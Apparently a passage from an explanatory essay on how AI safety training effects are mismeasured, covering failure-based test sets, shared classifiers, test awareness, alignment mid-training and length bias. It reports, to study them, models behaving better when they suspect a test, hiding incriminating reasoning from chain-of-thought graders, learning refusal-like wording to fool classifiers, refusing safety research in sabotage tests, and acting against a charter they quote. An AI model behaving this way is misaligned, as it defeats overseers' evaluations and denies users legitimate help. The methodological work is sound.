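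Some developers now add safety material to pretraining. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) reports that, before any instruction tuning, a standard base model completed unsafe prompts in a harmful way 44% of the time, compared with 11% for one pretrained with safety in mind. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports 9.89% for its ordinary base model on a similar test, and 2.92% and 1.01% for two versions whose pretraining included safety reflections. The models differ between the papers, and the grading may too, so we shouldn't use these numbers to rank the methods.

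Starting points this different can greatly change the measured effect of a training stage. If the same safety stage brought each of these models to 1%, its measured effect would be 43 points for the worst model and almost zero for the best. To measure what all the safety data in a pipeline contributed, a developer would need a second base model pretrained without that data.

### Tests built from earlier failures

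Safety teams collect prompts that led to bad responses, train on some and test on others. OpenAI built its main safety benchmarks around cases that its existing models handled badly. Its factual-error test uses conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a mistake. OpenAI warns that error rates on such tests are much higher than in ordinary use.

The comparison between two models can also be misleading, and only partly because of regression to the mean. Suppose two models always respond the same way to a given prompt, so there is no noise, and each responds badly to 100 of the same 1,000 prompts. They share 40 of these failures. On a test made from the older model's 100 failures, the older model scores 0% and the newer one scores 60%, because it fails only the 40 shared prompts, although the two are equally safe overall. Running the older model again doesn't help, because it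 would fail on the same prompts. A test made from the newer model's failures would favour the older model by just as much.

A similar problem affects comparisons between companies' models. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute of whether four models would sabotage safety research. The researchers wrote some of the scenarios after seeing how Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.5 behaved, and chose topics likely to bring out unusual behaviour. Both models then often refused to help with the research. The choice of topics probably doesn't explain all of the refusals, but comparing the two models with GPT-5 on these scenarios would be unfair, because nobody chose the topics to provoke GPT-5.

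In one set of adversarial tests, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacking model that had not produced any training data. It also built the two tests of warnings and denied actions after Astra had finished training. Separating test data from training data in these ways makes it less likely that Astra had simply learned the test, but it doesn't remove the disadvantage for older models when the prompts were designed to defeat them.

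A sample of ordinary tasks is better for this purpose. OpenAI simulated Astra's behaviour on more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff and found about 53% fewer flags for serious misaligned behaviour than with Sol. In the targeted tests in the table, failures fell by 70% for warnings and 82% for workplace tasks without the policy. Selection may not explain the gap, because the tests measure different behaviour. Still, gains on deliberately difficult tests are likely to be larger than gains in ordinary use.

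### When one classifier selects and grades

A developer may use a safety classifier to choose which responses to train on, then use the same classifier to grade the trained model. The classifier's mistakes then affect both steps. If it misses one kind of unsafe response, training rewards the model for writing more responses of that kind, and the test counts them as safe. The numbers below are invented and show 100 responses to harmful requests.

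| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 60 | 80 |
| Unsafe, and the classifier notices | 36 | 5 |
| Unsafe, and the classifier misses it | 4 | 15 |

The classifier measured a 31-point drop in unsafe responses, from 36% to 5%, but the true drop was 20 points, from 40% to 20%. Adding test prompts would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

*When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) reports that safety classifiers can treat the wording of a refusal as a sign that a response is safe. Training on a classifier's choices could therefore teach a model to sound as if it is refusing. The remedy is to grade with a different classifier and have people check a random sample of the responses it graded, including ones it passed.

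Classifiers also raise false alarms. Souly and colleagues read a sample of the transcripts that a language model had flagged in the sabotage tests, and every transcript in the sample was a false positive. A developer who relied on the language model's flags might have reported that sabotage fell from one model to another when neither had sabotaged anything.

The 53% drop in flags in OpenAI's coding simulation is a less direct measure of behaviour than it seems, because the graders judged misalignment from the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in that reasoning. If the graders caught 80% of Sol's misbehaviour and only 38% of Astra's, they would raise 53% fewer flags for Astra even if the two models behaved identically. This probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because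 Astra also did much better in the workplace tests, which count outcomes.

### Models that suspect a test

A model may behave better when it realises it is being tested than it would in real use. If a training stage also makes the model better at recognising tests, this can distort the measured effect of that stage. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of tasks when it suspects a test and in 20% when it doesn't. Before training, it suspects a test in 20% of the test tasks, so its overall rate of misbehaviour is 16.4%. If training raises that share to 70% and changes nothing else, the rate falls to 7.4%. The measured improvement is 9 points, but users whose tasks never look like tests would see no improvement.

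Souly and colleagues counted how often models mentioned, without being asked, that they might be in a test. They also asked models to distinguish test transcripts from real ones.

| | Mentions a test, no reasoning | Mentions a test, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.5% | 36.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, pre-release | 12.7% | 17.1% |

Opus mentioned tests about half as often as Sonnet, but when asked directly, it was slightly better at recognising the sabotage tests, by 2 to 3 percentage points in some settings. So if a model doesn't mention a test, that is only weak evidence that it hasn't recognised it. A training stage could make a model mention tests less often while leaving its ability to recognise them unchanged or even improving it.

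The test procedure can also hide suspicion. Another model plays the user and supplies the results of the tested model's actions. It can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try again, and often does so after the tested model has remarked on being tested. Counting only the last version would miss many of those remarks, so Souly and colleagues measure them separately in the last version, in any version, and as an average over all versions.

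Making tests more realistic only partly hides that they are tests. The team copied the tools and instructions of Claude Code, a coding assistant, and ran everyday tasks through the copy. The best model could tell these transcripts from real ones only 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But all the models still judged the sabotage scenarios to be more test-like than real use. The tasks themselves can reveal a test, since few people ask a model to do such research. This matters less if the same task would also look suspicious in real use, because the model would behave the same way there.

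To separate suspicion from better behaviour, a developer has to vary the model's suspicion that it is being tested without changing the weights. One way is to run the checkpoints from before and after training on the same scenarios twice, once with text that makes a test seem likely and once with text that makes it seem unlikely. In the invented example, the two checkpoints would score the same within each version, which would show that the 9-point gain came from suspicion. This method only works if the text changes how likely the model considers a test to be, so the developer should check that too.

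Selecting only the existing transcripts in which the model didn't mention a test repeats the mistake in the civics-course example, because training can change which transcripts remain. The selection also includes every transcript in which the model recognised the test but didn't mention it.

### Does safety mid-training survive later stages?

Developers can't demonstrate the right behaviour for every situation, so some add a stage of mid-training on documents that describe how an AI should behave. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested this with control runs. They invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages, and trained three arms:

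- The charter arm read documents about clerks who follow a charter of fairness rules. (It has nothing to do with the Apertus charter.)
- The coin arm read documents about clerks who always pick the cheapest crew.
- The control arm read unrelated documents.

Every arm then went through instruction tuning and supervised training on 8,192 assignments in which the cheapest crew was also the one the charter required. These examples teach the task but not whether to choose a crew by charter or by price. The test used assignments in which the charter required a crew other than the cheapest.

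With 190 million tokens of mid-training, the charter arm of GLM-4.5-Air (110 billion parameters) followed the charter 90% of the time, and the coin arm picked the cheapest crew 92% of the time. Mid-training therefore had a large effect on how the model interpreted identical later examples.

The effect was also fragile. Replacing 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with ones that favoured the opposite motive reduced how often the charter arm followed the charter by 77 percentage points, to 13%. The coin arm's preference for the cheapest crew fell from 92% to 46%. In conversation, the altered charter model still discussed and endorsed the charter about as much as before, so a safety evaluation made of questions about values would have missed the change in its behaviour.

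The measured effect also depends on which rules are tested. In another experiment, the later training clearly demonstrated five of the charter's seven rules. Models in both the charter and control arms learned those five, so mid-training seemed to add nothing. Mid-training raised compliance with the two rules that appeared only there from 19% to 53% for GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% for Gemma 3 27B. Those two rules are the better test, since mid-training is supposed to cover what later stages leave out, and the results on them are modest.

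Replacing supervised training with reinforcement learning weakened the effect further, a sign of strong interaction between training stages. Baines and colleagues used another model, Gemma 4 26B, for these runs. After supervised training on ambiguous assignments, the charter arm followed the charter 34% more than the control arm. After reinforcement learning without visible reasoning, the difference was only 8%, and both arms usually chose the cheapest crew.

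The 8% is uncertain. The charter arm had 190 million tokens of mid-training in this comparison and the control arm only 50 million, so some of the difference could come from the amount of training. This mismatch is less of a problem for the fall from 34% to 8%, because it applies to both figures. Most conditions also had just one run.

When the model could reason visibly, the charter arm started with a moderate lead, which shrank slightly after 256 steps of reinforcement learning. The model in that arm sometimes quoted the charter word for word in its reasoning, then chose the cheapest crew anyway. It had kept the information from mid-training, but later training had changed how it used that information. The researchers acknowledge that larger companies may have better methods. A game about trading ships is also far simpler than most situations that matter for safety.

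### Longer answers

Helpfulness has no single correct answer, so developers often measure it by preference. AlpacaEval, for example, has a judge model choose between the tested model's response and a reference response. Judges tend to prefer longer responses even when the extra text adds little, so part of the Apertus 8B model's 12-point gain from preference training may come from longer responses.

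A length control can show how much of a training stage's measured gain comes from longer responses. Suppose a model wins 30% of comparisons before a stage and 45% after it, and its responses become 50% longer. The developer then asks the earlier checkpoint for responses that are 50% longer, and it wins 40%. Asking for longer responses therefore accounts for 10 of the 15 points gained. Whether to subtract those 10 points depends on what the developer wants to estimate. They are part of the stage's real effect on helpfulness if readers benefit from the extra detail, but not if readers only have more to read.

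Another approach is to adjust the scores. OpenAI does this for HealthBench, a set of health conversations. HealthBench uses a list of criteria instead of preferences, but it has the same problem, because a longer response has more chances to meet a criterion. OpenAI calculates

adjusted score = score − 2.99 × (length − 2,000) / 500

where length is the average number of characters in a response. Responses shorter than 2,000 characters therefore gain points.

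| Model | Average length | Score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,764 | 55.6 | 57.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,760 | 56.9 | 58.3 |

GPT-5.5 leads Astra by 1.5 points before the adjustment and trails it by 1.8 points afterwards. Astra leads with any penalty above about 1.4 points per 500 characters. OpenAI's penalties for its four versions of HealthBench range from 0.20 to 3.92, so the right value varies between tests. On HealthBench Professional, which covers clinicians' questions, Astra leads all the models in the comparison with or without the adjustment, so that result is much easier to trust.
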